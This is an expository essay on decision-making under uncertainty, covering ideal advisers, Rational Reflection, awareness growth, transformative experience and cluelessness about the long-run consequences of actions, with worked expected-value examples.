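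Kolodny and MacFarlane reply with the example of a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best choice in light of all the facts, but the driver should still slow down. Suppose that, compared with slowing down, speeding is worth 1 if there is no crash and −10,000 if there is, and the chance of a crash is 1 per cent. The expected value of speeding is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −99.01. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, and hitting it were worth −10, the expected value would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. Both cases have the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. Kolodny and MacFarlane report the philosopher Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that knowing what would be best in each case gives you only an order of preference, when you also need to know how much better or worse each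 option would be.

The same thing happens with an ideal adviser. Suppose you think there is a 60 per cent chance that it would rate option X better than the alternative by 1, and a 40 per cent chance that it would rate X worse by 10. It would probably choose X. But the expected difference is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$$

so you should choose the alternative.

The corrected rule is to estimate the values the adviser would assign, and not only what it would choose. For each assessment the adviser might make, you need your credence $p_i$ that it would make that one, and the value $v_i(a)$ that it would then give to option $a$. You choose the option with the highest

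$$\sum_i p_i \, v_i(a)$$

With two options, you only need the difference between them. For Jill, the rule gives the same numbers as the right-hand column of the table.

The rule requires the advisers' scores to share a common scale. Jill's possible advisers meet this requirement, because they disagree only about which drug is lethal and all give a healthy John a score of 100. But two of Greenie's advisers disagree about how much prestige matters, so their scores have no common unit, and the rule doesn't supply one.

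Feldman objects more generally that people usually turn to expected values because they can't tell which act would in fact be best, yet calculating an expected value takes even more information. You need to know every possible outcome of the act, with its value and probability. He points out that a real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in various doses and combinations, and that each would have thousands of possible outcomes. One outcome he describes is that the patient recovers well enough to conceive a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler.

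A rough estimate is often enough, which makes the complaint about numbers less serious. Given the other figures, A is better for Jill than guessing as long as John's death is worth less than 60 on her scale, and any reasonable doctor would value it below that. She doesn't need to know whether it is −1,000 or −5,000. But this works because one difference is much larger than the others she has listed, and it doesn't answer Feldman's worry about possible outcomes she has left out.

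### Whether "ought" follows the facts

Some philosophers would say that Jill ought to give the drug that will cure John, although she can't know which one it is. On this objectivist view, what you ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not you know them. Others say that she ought to give A because "ought" depends on her evidence. A popular compromise is that "ought" has two senses, so both sides are right. Jackson (2024), in *A Correction to the Key Thought*, thinks this compromise overlooks a real moral disagreement. He argues that it is wrong to take unjustified risks with people's lives even if no harm results.

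Advice is hard to explain if "ought" depends on the decider's evidence. Suppose a rescuer says that she ought to leave both shafts open, and someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A replies, "No, you ought to block A." He isn't making a claim about her evidence, which she has already assessed correctly. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that distinguishing different senses of "ought" doesn't explain the "No" either, because the two speakers would then not be disagreeing.

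They also describe an adviser who knows more about water than the rescuers but doesn't know where the miners are. He can see that if the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and send all the water into shaft B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide, killing one miner wherever the miners are. So he tells them to block A, which will certainly save nine. Neither an adviser with all the facts nor one with only the rescuers' evidence would recommend this.

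This adviser is a better model for most real experts than an omniscient one, because he also has gaps in his knowledge and allows for them. Similarly, an ideal reasoner with only Jill's evidence would give drug A. But a decider can still be unsure what such a reasoner would think of a harder question. She then needs to consider how it would probably value each option, as well as which one it would most likely choose.

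The dispute about the word makes almost no difference to the decision in these cases. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, says that what would be right given all the facts is a moral theory's ideal but has little practical importance. When deciding, he says, we should aim at what is right given what we have reason to believe. He uses an early version of the miners case, which he credits to Donald Regan, to show that this can't mean doing whatever is most likely to be right given all the facts. In that case we should choose the act that is sure to save nine miners, even though it is certain not to be the right act given all the facts.

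A further question is which evidence counts when someone could have asked for advice but didn't. In *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, Holly Smith discusses Linda, an academic whom a gunman forces to fire one of two handguns at a student. One of the guns is loaded. Linda has a minute to inspect them but is too flustered to do it. When the minute is up, she knows only that gun A is slightly more likely to misfire, so she picks it, and it turns out to be loaded. Some philosophers say she should have picked gun B, because a reasonable person would have looked and known it was empty. Smith replies that Linda was wrong not to look, but that once the minute had passed she had to choose using the beliefs she actually had.

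That seems correct for someone deciding what to do. If Jill had time to telephone and didn't, she made a mistake, but she should still give A, because she can't now act on the answer she would have got. Holly Smith makes the same point with the example of a woman who foolishly takes out a mortgage she can't afford but should still pay the monthly bill.

### Advice for someone who isn't ideal

Even when you know exactly what an ideal adviser would choose, that choice can be wrong for you. Michael Smith adapts an example from Gary Watson about a man who is so angry after a bad loss at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk across the court to shake hands. But he isn't calm, and he may well hit the other man if he gets that close, so he should go to the locker room and cool down instead.

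The player's ideal self can safely walk across the court to shake hands, but the player himself might lose his temper and hit his opponent. Suppose that shaking hands is worth 5, hitting his opponent is worth −50, and he has a 30% chance of losing his temper. The expected value of going over is then 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 50 = −11.5.

Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, discusses this case and that of a man who keeps making logical mistakes and could take a course in logic. He plainly has a reason to take it, but his ideally rational self would have no reason to enrol because it never makes logical mistakes.

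Both cases involve what Robert Shope, in 1978, called the conditional fallacy. This is the mistake of explaining a fact by what would be true under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the fact. The man has a reason to study logic because he is bad at it. He would not have that reason if he were perfectly rational, so we can't find it by asking what he would do then.

Michael Smith's solution is to treat the ideal self as an adviser rather than an example. You ask what your ideal self would want you to do, as you are, rather than what it would do in your place. The squash player's ideal self knows about his temper and tells him to leave the court. The poor reasoner's ideal self tells him to take the course. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* reports Sobel's point that Railton's theory already avoids the problem this way, since Lonnie-Plus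 advises Lonnie and doesn't choose for himself.

Sometimes the adviser should even recommend the less sensible option. Smith imagines a man who cares only about pleasure and pain, and who would get more pleasure in the long run from eating an apple than a chocolate. His ideal self would eat the apple. But the chocolate is in front of him, and he can resist it only by doing something painful, such as pinching himself hard. If the pain would outweigh the extra pleasure from the apple, his ideal self will want him to eat the chocolate.

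A review of Smith's essay collection *Ethics and the A Priori* doubts that advice and example are so different. An angry player's ideal self has to be recognisably him, so it might understand his anger and set an example that suits it, by leaving the court quietly and with dignity. The reviewer adds that some people hate being advised when angry and would respond better to the challenge of being the most gracious loser their opponent has ever played. This is a fair point about motivation, but it doesn't show that the player should copy whatever a calm person would do, because an example adjusted to suit his temper already takes his anger into account, as advice would.

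The reviewer also notes that the squash player probably has a reason to become calmer in future. This suggests that the adviser should treat the player's temper as fixed only when advising him about the immediate future, because he can't change it in the next minute. An adviser who also treated it as fixed when advising him about the next year would expect too little of him.

### What the repair leaves unsolved

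Following the ideal adviser's advice instead of its example allows for a decider's temper but not for her ignorance. Suppose B is in fact the cure. Jill's fully informed self, thinking only of what would be best for Jill to do, would want her to give B. The change from example to advice therefore makes no difference to the drug case. Jackson uses the case against Smith's 1994 theory of moral rightness, in which the fully rational self has all the relevant true beliefs. If Jill ought to give A, the theory gives the wrong answer. If she ought to give B, the theory can't explain why a conscientious doctor gives A, thinking it right, even though she knows her fully informed self would want something else. Jackson recommends dropping the requirement of full information.

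Smith instead says that his book was about what people have reason to do given the facts. To find out what someone has reason to do given her limited information, we can take the value her ideal self places on each outcome and weight it by how likely she thinks each option is to bring it about. This amounts to the corrected rule, and for Jill it gives A. It is a good answer for someone making a decision, though she can no longer find out what to do simply by asking what her ideal self would want her to do.

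Sušnik asks why the adviser should be your own ideal self, since any well-informed observer who reasoned perfectly would seem to give equally good advice. That is true for Jill's question about the drugs. The squash player needs an adviser who knows what he is like when he loses, but a friend could know that. Your ideal self has a special claim to advise you only when the advice depends on what you care about, and a self very different from you is a doubtful guide to that. Bernard Williams, whose theory of reasons Smith was developing, thought such problems could always arise as long as the improved person differed at all from the actual one, but an adviser who didn't differ from you would know nothing you don't.

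Some people also can't use the advice they need. Robert Johnson imagines a man who wakes up believing that he is James Bond. His ideal self would tell him to see a doctor, but he can't act on that reason because he doesn't think anything is wrong with him. If he could see that he was deluded, he would already be partly cured. Johnson concludes that Smith's repair breaks the link between a person's reasons and what could move him to act. Tubert disagrees in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, arguing that the adviser is so closely tied to the actual person's psychology that the reasons it provides can't be external to him. Sušnik returns to Williams, who required only a sound route of reasoning from the man's present motives to the action. An obstacle such as the delusion might have to be removed before the man could follow that route.

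Whichever view of reasons is right, the man who thinks he is James Bond won't get to hospital by consulting an imaginary adviser, so someone else will have to take him.

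## Estimating what an ideal reasoner would conclude

Jill could estimate what a fully informed doctor would think because she had only two possibilities to consider. Someone choosing between two charities can't list everything an ideal reasoner would weigh, let alone say what the reasoner would conclude. Clifton thinks this person can still form beliefs about the reasoner's conclusion, and proposes a principle for using those beliefs.

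### Ideal Reflection

The principle grew out of Clifton's puzzle about what effective altruists mean by "the" expected value. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours writes that explicit estimates of expected value are sometimes useful, but that rules of thumb or gut intuitions are often better. Clifton asks by what standard they are better. If they are better because they lead to higher expected value, there must be an expected value separate from the one we explicitly estimate. The value that the ideal agent would assign can be this separate value, because it is still somebody's expected value but the rest of us can be wrong about it.

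We could then try to get as close as possible to the ideal agent's figure. Clifton objects that this leaves open what closeness means, why it should matter, and how we would know that a method had brought us closer. Ideal Reflection instead requires our expectations to match what we expect the ideal agent's to be. Write $E$ for your expected values and $E^*$ for the ideal agent's, which you don't know. For any two uncertain quantities $X$ and $Y$, such as total welfare under two policies,

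$$E(X) > E(Y) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E(E^*(X)) > E(E^*(Y))$$

Suppose the saver has the engineering firm's accounts but has only skimmed them. Her hunch is that the shares are worth £800, but she thinks an ideal reasoner who had seen the same accounts would be equally likely to value them at £700 or at −£300. The average is £200, which is less than the £300 from the savings account. Under Ideal Reflection, she can't keep expecting the shares to be better.

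This resembles the law of total expectation, a theorem about perfect reasoners:

$$E(X) = E(E(X \mid \text{future evidence}))$$

A perfect reasoner waiting for the client to announce a shortlist already values the shares at the average of the values she might give them afterwards. But she is uncertain about evidence that hasn't arrived, whereas the saver is uncertain about what the accounts in front of her imply, which a perfect reasoner would already know. The law therefore doesn't establish Ideal Reflection, which needs its own defence. Clifton mostly argues by extension that, since philosophers already recommend deferring to versions of ourselves that are better placed in some way, it seems reasonable to defer to the best-placed version too.

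### Doubting your own reasoning

One of those versions has the same evidence and responds to it perfectly. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, considers a principle that connects your credence in a proposition $A$ with the credence that would be most rational in your situation:

$$\text{Cr}(A \mid \text{the rational credence in } A \text{ is } n) = n$$

His best case for something of this kind is a pilot flying alone who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airstrip 50 miles beyond her destination. She then notices that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet, a height at which lack of oxygen can impair a person's judgement while leaving her feeling perfectly well. The reading is no evidence about the fuel, but it would still be grossly irrational for her to rely on her calculation.

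The pilot should become less confident, even though lack of oxygen can produce errors in either direction. She was already almost certain, so her credence can't be much too low but could be much too high. Suppose it was 0.99, and she now thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her evidence supports only 0.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.89, which may be too low to justify turning towards the further airstrip.

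Doubting a credence isn't enough reason to change it, however. Christensen imagines Ava, whose credence that a Democrat will win the next presidential election is 0.7. She doubts that this is exactly what her evidence supports, but has no reason to think it too high rather than too low, so she can reasonably keep it. Brayden, a staunch Republican, has the same credence but then learns that he nearly always overestimates the chance of things he dreads, so he should lower it. An altruist who suspects that her model leaves things out therefore needs to know whether her estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

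An unmarked clock like the one in Ahmed and Salow's example poses a problem for Rational Reflection. When Chloe looks, the hand is at 21, and the rational response is a credence of 0.3 that it is at 21, 0.2 for each neighbouring minute, 0.1 for the next one out on each side, and a little for positions further away. Chloe knows that the rational credences follow this pattern wherever the hand is, peaking at its true position. So if she supposes that 0.3 is the rational credence in 21, she can infer that the hand is at 21, and on that supposition her credence should be 1. Rational Reflection requires it to be 0.3, which is the same contradiction that arose with the two surveyors.

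Chloe's case is a problem for Ideal Reflection too. If the hand isn't at 21, the rational credence in 21 is lower than 0.3. Averaging over the positions the hand might be in, she expects an ideal reasoner's credence in 21 to be about 0.2. If she can choose between 25p and a ticket that pays £1 if the hand is at 21, her own credence makes the ticket worth 30p. But she expects an ideal reasoner to value it at about 20p, so Ideal Reflection requires her to take the 25p. Chloe has already responded perfectly to her evidence, so following the principle would move her away from the ideal.

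One possible solution is to stipulate that the ideal agent is certain of being ideal, but Christensen argues that even if Chloe never misreads her experience, she has no grounds for being certain of that. He suggests that Rational Reflection might need a restriction, or that people like Chloe can't avoid breaking some rule of good reasoning. In a later paper, *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, he finds good reasons to reject even New Rational Reflection, a version designed to allow for special cases. In *New Rational Reflection and Internalism about Rationality*, Lasonen-Aarnio suspects that all such principles account for some kinds of uncertainty about what is rational but not others.

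These are good reasons not to treat Ideal Reflection as a universal law, but they matter less to someone whose reasoning is plainly worse than ideal. The pilot should still take her altimeter seriously, and the saver should still consider what a careful reader of the accounts would think.

### Deferring to a more aware self

The pilot knew what the possibilities were, but Steele and Stefánsson are interested in people who suspect that they don't. These people expect awareness growth, which means becoming aware of possibilities, or of distinctions between them, that they hadn't considered.

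Imagine that you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You have thought of sunny weather and cloudy weather, with credence 0.4 in each. You suspect there is some other kind of weather that would matter, but can't think what it is (it is mist). You give the remaining 0.2 to a catch-all, which is a placeholder for possibilities you can't yet describe. Awareness Reflection relates your credences now, $P$, to the credences $P^+$ that you might have once you are more aware:

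$$P(A \mid \text{my more aware credences are } P^+) = P^+(A)$$

The rule applies only if the new awareness is the only change, so that your later self is otherwise just as rational and well informed as you are now. If you can say which credences you might end up with, and how likely each set is, your present credence must equal their average, weighted by probability. For example, if you expect your credence in sun to become either 0.6 or 0.2, with equal probability, it should be 0.4 now. You may expect a large change, but you should not expect your credence to rise or fall on average, because then you would have no reason to wait before changing it.

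Steele and Stefánsson also show that someone who breaks the rule can lose money for certain. Suppose you think there is an even chance that your more aware credence in sun will be 0.4, but on that supposition your credence in sun now is 0.6. A bookmaker sells you three bets, each at a price you consider fair:

| Bet | You pay | You receive |
|---|---|---|
| It is sunny and your later credence is 0.4 | £30 | £100 if so |
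| Your later credence is not 0.4 | £30 | £60 if so |
| Your later credence is 0.4 | £10 | £20 if so |

You have paid £70. If your later credence isn't 0.4, you get £60 back and have lost £10. If it is 0.4, you get £20, and the bookmaker then offers you £40 for a bet that pays him £100 if it is sunny. That price is fair at your new credence, so you accept. Anything you win on the first bet now goes to him, so you have again lost £10.

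The argument works only for someone who can say which credences she might have after the change. She must be able to predict how what she becomes aware of could affect her opinions about things she already has in mind, though she needn't predict what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may not apply to someone who can't do this. It also doesn't apply if she expects the change to come with mind-altering drugs, or with an experience so disruptive that she would no longer regard her later self as a better judge.

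They extend the idea from credences to preferences. If you expect that you would rather stay at home once you had thought of the weather you've overlooked, you should already prefer to stay at home. Otherwise you would be willing to pay now to stop your more aware self from changing the plan, which seems irrational. They contrast this with a father of toddlers who has a vasectomy in case he wants another child once he has forgotten the sleepless nights. Binding himself can be sensible because his later self will remember less.

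Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, requires you to defer to whichever of your states of opinion you judge superior, whether earlier or later. If you expect to forget some things and then learn others, neither state is adequate as it stands. Spohn thinks you would then have to ask what you would have believed if you had learned without forgetting. Nobody ever has those beliefs, so someone who starts by deferring only to her actual past and future selves can end up having to defer to a hypothetical one.

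### Putting the unknown in a column

The catch-all is more important when the stakes are higher. Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counteract climate change, and even people who study the proposal say that most of its side effects are unknown. Steele and Stefánsson model the decision with a column for each outcome the policy-maker can describe and a catch-all column, headed "??", for those she can't.

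Suppose she gives the outcomes she can describe a total probability of 0.9, and that across them geoengineering is better than doing without it by 10 on average. She gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and thinks geoengineering will be worse by 120 in that case.

| | Outcomes she can describe (0.9) | ?? (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray the particles | 10 | −120 | −3 |
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

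The total is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3, so she should not go ahead. She can reasonably refuse geoengineering even if she prefers it on every possibility she can name. Her caution follows from maximising expected value with one more column, although people often treat such caution as a departure from expected value. Awareness Reflection also explains why she needs the column. She can't justify refusing an option that looks better now by saying she expects to think worse of it later, because that expectation should already have lowered her estimate.

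Her known outcomes may also be too coarse. "Severe smog" covers both smog with everything else unchanged and smog with some further disruption that she can't describe. She can give the unknown part its own small catch-all within the smog column, but this only works if she can fully describe at least one version of the outcome. If every outcome depends on some feature she has never thought of, she has no fully described case to compare with the rest.

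Steele and Stefánsson argue that this is less unusual than it looks. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without considering whether it would be a collision or a swooping magpie. She can still give such an incident a rough probability and judge that she would rather be in a car if it happened. The policy-maker's catch-all is vaguer, but she can still use what she knows to judge it. She might expect it to be bad, for instance, because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often disrupted nature and society.

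The comparison with cycling is fair but limited, because the cyclist knows roughly how bad road incidents get. In the table, changing the catch-all from −120 to −80 raises the total to +1 and changes the decision. A history of unpleasant surprises is a reason to make the catch-all negative, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the value should be above or below −90. DiGiovanni thinks any precise figure for such a catch-all would be arbitrary.

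### Becoming a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised a related doubt about personal decisions. Some experiences are transformative, meaning you can't know what they are like until you have had them. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. If what parenthood would be like for you matters to the choice, Paul thinks you can't choose rationally by comparing the values of the outcomes. At most, you can consider how much you value discovering what it is like.

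Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that the change is radical and explain it as awareness growth. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness she had never imagined, in which she can still function reasonably well. Or she may find that her enjoyment depends on how sociable the child is, which had never occurred to her. Before having a child, she doesn't know what the possible experiences are, which is different from not knowing which of them she will have.

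They deny that this makes a rational choice impossible. She can put the experiences she can't describe into a catch-all and ask how someone exactly like her, except more aware, would value it. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her more aware self would value it at 20 and a 30 per cent chance of −30. She should then value it at 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. (This simple average assumes that her values before and after are on the same scale, and that becoming more aware won't change how likely she thinks the catch-all is.)

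Steele and Stefánsson suggest estimating these probabilities by watching similar people who have had the experience and remembering how earlier decisions of the same kind turned out. Someone who has changed careers twice, for example, may have found some of the surprises moderately good and others moderately bad. If parenthood might change a person's fundamental values, they advise her to defer only to the future selves she would regard as more enlightened.

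This reply is convincing about parenthood because many parents were once like her. Someone who wants to know what an ideal reasoner would conclude about a charity's total effects has nobody comparable to observe, but she has seen her own opinions change as she thought harder. A 2026 proposal tries to estimate the ideal reasoner's conclusion from those changes.

### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

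West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, gives the example of a campaign against eating beef. You may know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and also that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. If you have never put these facts together, you may think that the campaign obviously reduces suffering on farms. When somebody points out the connection, you get the result of reasoning you hadn't done rather than a new fact. West proposes that we treat unawareness in general as unfinished reasoning.

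Let $v$ be your current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let $V^*$ be the estimate you would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that your successive estimates form a martingale, which means that your estimate at each stage equals the average of the estimates you might hold next. The justification is the one Steele and Stefánsson give for awareness. If you can foresee that thinking harder will lower your estimate, you should lower it now.

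*Logical Induction* (2016) provides a formal model for this assumption. It describes reasoners that revise their probabilities as they spend longer working out the consequences of what they know. Roughly, its theorems show that such a reasoner's present expectation of a quantity equals the expectation it expects to have later. People don't always reason so well. For instance, until Brayden corrected for his pessimism, anyone who knew about it could have predicted which way further thought ought to move him.

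Now let $R$ be the total squared movement that you expect in your estimate from here on. In a martingale, what you have learned so far doesn't help you predict the direction of later changes, so their expected squares simply add up, and $R$ is the variance of $V^*$ around $v$. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the probability that unlimited reflection would reverse your ranking of the two actions:

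$$P(\text{flip}) \le \frac{1}{1 + v^2/R}$$

If $v$ is 10 and $R$ is 25, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + 100/25) = 0.2. This worst case occurs only if $V^*$ has a 20 per cent chance of being exactly 0 and an 80 per cent chance of being 12.5. If $V^*$ followed a bell curve with the same average and variance, the chance of a reversal would be about 2 per cent.

The bound helps you decide when to stop thinking, but it doesn't determine which action to choose. If your estimates are a martingale, the average of the verdicts you might eventually reach is already $v$, so Ideal Reflection favours the first action whenever $v$ is positive, even if a reversal is quite likely. This result depends mainly on the martingale assumption, which is what an opponent should challenge. You can be unable to predict which way your estimate will move without expecting it to move by zero on average. DiGiovanni similarly argues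 that not knowing the net direction of consequences we haven't thought of doesn't entitle us to treat the good and the bad as exactly balanced.

### Where the estimate of R comes from

To use the bound, you also need a figure for $R$. West argues that people tend to think of the most important considerations first, at least in their own view. Someone choosing between two research projects soon asks how useful the results would be, and considers "which project seems cooler to my friend Bob" very late, if at all. If the changes tend to get smaller, you can estimate the remaining change from the change so far.

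Suppose each new consideration uses up a fixed share of the squared movement your estimate has left, and the latest one moved the estimate by 5 and left it at 10. The squared movement was 25, and how much more squared movement to expect depends on the share.

| Share used up each time | $R$ still to come | Highest possible chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 25 | 0.20 |
| One fifth | 100 | 0.50 |
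| One tenth | 225 | 0.69 |

West uses a more flexible model, in which an unexpectedly large change raises the estimate of how much change is still to come. But the table shows that this estimate depends heavily on how quickly surprises get smaller, and we can't estimate that rate very precisely from a short run of past changes.

Chess programs face a version of this problem. A move that wins a pawn can be a blunder if one of your knights is pinned, and you may only notice this after looking further. Stockfish, the leading program, searches in rounds of increasing depth and stops according to several rules, one of which depends on how often its preferred move has changed. In West's example, the preferred move changes on the 16th round, so the program continues searching. The preferred move changes back on the 18th and stays the same for three rounds, and the program then plays it. Frequent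 changes lead to more searching and less confidence in the current choice, but the search still ends.

Pedro Afonso, commenting on West's essay, objects that chess engines can rely on such methods because developers trained them on huge numbers of games, so new positions resemble ones they were effectively trained on. They can fail spectacularly on unfamiliar positions, and Afonso thinks we can't assume that the future will resemble the cases we know. West replies that the inequality holds for any distribution, but grants that the estimate of $R$ doesn't and that it warrants some scepticism. He still thinks that asking how large $R$ is counts as progress, because you should act for some values and clearly shouldn't for others.

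If this reply is right, the mathematics still holds, but the altruist has no number she can trust. Stockfish's programmers could also check their stopping rule by seeing whether it won games, but nobody can look up which of two charities an ideal reasoner would have preferred.

The altruist's record of changed minds is also hard to interpret. In *AMA*, a 2026 question-and-answer thread with DiGiovanni, West asks for a clear case in which a consideration took people from confidence in one view of an action's value to confidence in the opposite view. He doubts that early efforts to raise awareness of AI risks qualify, since he guesses that most people involved already thought they might be doing harm. If he is right, they judged their own uncertainty better than a dramatic reversal would imply. But their $R$ was then large to begin with, so the example does not suggest that the movement in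 opinion is nearly over.

West acknowledges a further limit. Bob might become an influential politician in five years, which could make his opinion of the project the most important consideration. The decider would still be right, from her own perspective, to think about it last, but her estimate of $R$ would be far too small. Some unawareness also involves more than failing to combine facts you already have. Steele and Stefánsson mention that nobody had the concept of an electron before the late nineteenth century. A perfect reasoner might have included electrons among its hypotheses anyway, but a person who just kept thinking along familiar lines might never have thought of them.

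### What it is to expect something of an ideal agent

The comparative judgements that Clifton asks for don't need numbers like these. People might reach them by building a simple model or consulting a rule of thumb, and treating the result as evidence about what the ideal agent would think. But Clifton finds such judgements a bit mysterious. Each is supposed to be an expectation, so it should come from weighing, however crudely, how plausible each outcome is and how much is at stake. Clifton has no full account of what makes it an expectation rather than a guess about the most likely verdict or the middle one.

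The option that the ideal agent would probably rate slightly better can have the lower expected rating, because the ideal agent might rate it much worse. Someone can see this difference if she can list the possible ratings. Otherwise, she may say "I expect the ideal agent would favour this charity" without being able to tell whether she has weighed the stakes or just consulted her own liking for the charity again.

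DiGiovanni agrees that the notion is unclear, but thinks impartial altruists aspire to this vague sort of expectation, and uses it to state the first premise of the unawareness argument. So Clifton and DiGiovanni accept much the same standard for justifying a choice. There may also be no single ideal agent to have expectations about, which could make the answer even less determinate. Clifton suspects that people who regularly asked what an ideal agent would believe would become much less certain about the net effects of their actions, because such an agent would have vastly more hypotheses and perhaps entirely different concepts. Clifton proposed Ideal Reflection partly to make sense of how effective altruists talk about expected value, but thinks it is a good argument that they are clueless.

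## Checking whether your model of the consequences is complete enough

DiGiovanni thinks that an altruist who asks which action an ideal agent would favour currently has no good grounds for any answer. He argued for this in a series of posts in 2025 and restated the argument in June 2026 as three premises about impartial preferences. An impartial preference is a preference for one action over another based on an impartial altruistic comparison of their possible consequences.

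- The normative premise sets a standard. To justify an impartial preference for A over B, you need an argument that A has the higher expected value, in the sense that you expect your idealised self, who could take every possible consequence into account, to value it more highly. It isn't enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb.
- The conceptual premise is that if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no argument for expecting your idealised self to value A more highly than B, less highly, or equally. The two expected values are then incomparable.
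- The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two actions' possible consequences is in fact that coarse, because of unawareness if nothing else.

DiGiovanni concludes that we aren't justified in having an impartial preference for any action over any other. Doing nothing is one of the actions, so this doesn't favour inaction either. When a reader asked whether humans would always be this clueless, he replied that much more evidence and better models of the cosmos might let us compare some actions, though getting them seems very hard.

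### A range in place of a number

Suppose you are deciding whether to fund a project. The possibilities you can describe have a total probability of 0.9, and across them funding the project is better than not funding it by 10 on average. The catch-all has the remaining 0.1. You can think of reasons why the unknown effects might be very good or very bad, and you don't know how to weigh them. As far as you can tell, the difference between funding and not funding in the catch-all could reasonably be anything from −120 to 120.

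| Value difference in the catch-all | Known part (0.9 × 10) | Unknown part (0.1 × value) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −120 | 9 | −12 | −3 |
| −90 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 120 | 9 | 12 | 21 |

The policy-maker considering geoengineering used the figures in the top row and decided against it. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) implies that she had no grounds for choosing that row over the others. DiGiovanni keeps the whole range, from −3 to 21, as an imprecise expected value. One option is better than another only if its expected value is higher on every reasonable way of filling in the numbers. The project's is higher on most of them but lower on some, so funding it and not funding it are incomparable.

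Averaging the range to get 9 requires choosing weights. You only have a range because you found no good reason to favour some values over others, so even equal weights would be another arbitrary choice.

The range also doesn't mean that the options are roughly equal, because a small bonus wouldn't settle the choice, just as it wouldn't between Greenie's two jobs. Adding a bonus of 1 to the project would shift the range to −2 to 22, and only a bonus of more than 3 would put the project ahead.

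Two options can have overlapping ranges and still be comparable. Suppose a second project has the same unknown effects as the first but is worth 1 less overall. Its range is −4 to 20, which overlaps almost completely with the first project's. The first is still better, because it is worth 1 more whatever the value of the unknown effects.

Finding an action that is sure to do some good may help less than you expect. Suppose a small, safe project is worth exactly 1 however you fill in the numbers. It is better than doing nothing, but it is incomparable with the large project, which might be worth anywhere from −3 to 21. DiGiovanni points out that you would then have no impartial reason to choose the safe project over the large one. And if running the safe project stops somebody else from running the large one, the safe project's value becomes 1 minus the large project's value, which is anywhere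 from −20 to 4.

A model can leave out some effects and still be complete enough for the decision. To check hers, a decider can look for the value at which the choice reverses, which is −90 in the table, and ask whether she has any reason to think the unknown effects can't be that bad. If she could show that the difference is no worse than −80, the total would be at least 1, and she could fund the project without knowing what the unknown effects are.

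The check is unreliable when the limits of the range are close to the reversal point. Someone who sets the lower limit at −89 can compare the options, while someone who sets it at −91 can't, although neither could justify choosing one figure over the other. DiGiovanni accepts that the figures in his method are arbitrary too, and describes the method as the least bad way of formalising a vague state of mind. The arbitrariness matters less if reasonable values extend far beyond the reversal point, as he thinks they do for an altruist.

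### A shared gap and a missing verdict

People who doubt advice in such cases often confuse two objections. One is that a real expert may have the same gap in her model as you do. If the conservationist asks a biologist who has also never considered that the moth might become a pest, the biologist will advise releasing it. This is an objection to asking, and its seriousness depends on whom you ask. A biologist who has studied other introduced species has a smaller gap, so her answer is worth more.

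The other objection is that you have to work out an imagined adviser's answer from your own model, which lacks the information the answer depends on. If you could ask a perfect adviser, its answer would settle the matter, because it knows what is in the catch-all and what that is worth. For example, if it told you that the difference in the catch-all was −50, the total would be 4 and you should fund the project. Imagining a cleverer adviser doesn't help, because the more it knows that you don't, the less you can infer about its verdict from your model.

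The conceptual premise is about imagining, so evidence that experts have overlooked things wouldn't establish it. Nor would it be refuted by evidence that some experts overlook less, unless their testimony can give you what your own model can't.

### Why everyday decisions escape

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people face the same problems in fairly simple decisions. They can't model the consequences precisely, and there are always things they haven't thought of, yet presumably they aren't clueless about what to do. DiGiovanni replies that a gap in the model makes options incomparable only if the choice depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill it. He says everyday choices usually don't, because we understand well how the relevant things work and have a record of success in similar cases.

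Someone might wonder whether a sandwich could kill her in a way she has never thought of. She knows roughly what food does to a body, and she and many others have eaten sandwiches before. If this lets her give the catch-all a probability of only 0.001, then with the same values as before, the total is 0.999 × 10, plus or minus 0.001 × 120. That gives a range from 9.87 to 10.11, so the gap that remains can't affect the decision.

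Better information can also narrow a vague outcome. The saver's "firm wins" column covered both winning the contract at a healthy price and winning it with a ruinously low bid. Suppose the shares gain £2,500 in the first case and lose £1,500 in the second. A win is then worth £1,700 to her if she gives the healthy price a weight of 0.8, and −£700 if she gives it 0.2. DiGiovanni uses these weights to show how a vague outcome gets a range of values. With her original credence of 0.6 in a win, the shares are worth between −£820 and £620, so she can't compare them with the £300 from the savings account.

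But the saver can find out how often firms in this industry ruin themselves by bidding too low. If it happens between 5 and 10 per cent of the time, a win is worth between £2,100 and £2,300, and the shares are worth between £860 and £980. The shares are better than the savings account throughout that range. She still doesn't know exactly what "firm wins" will involve, but she knows enough to choose the shares.

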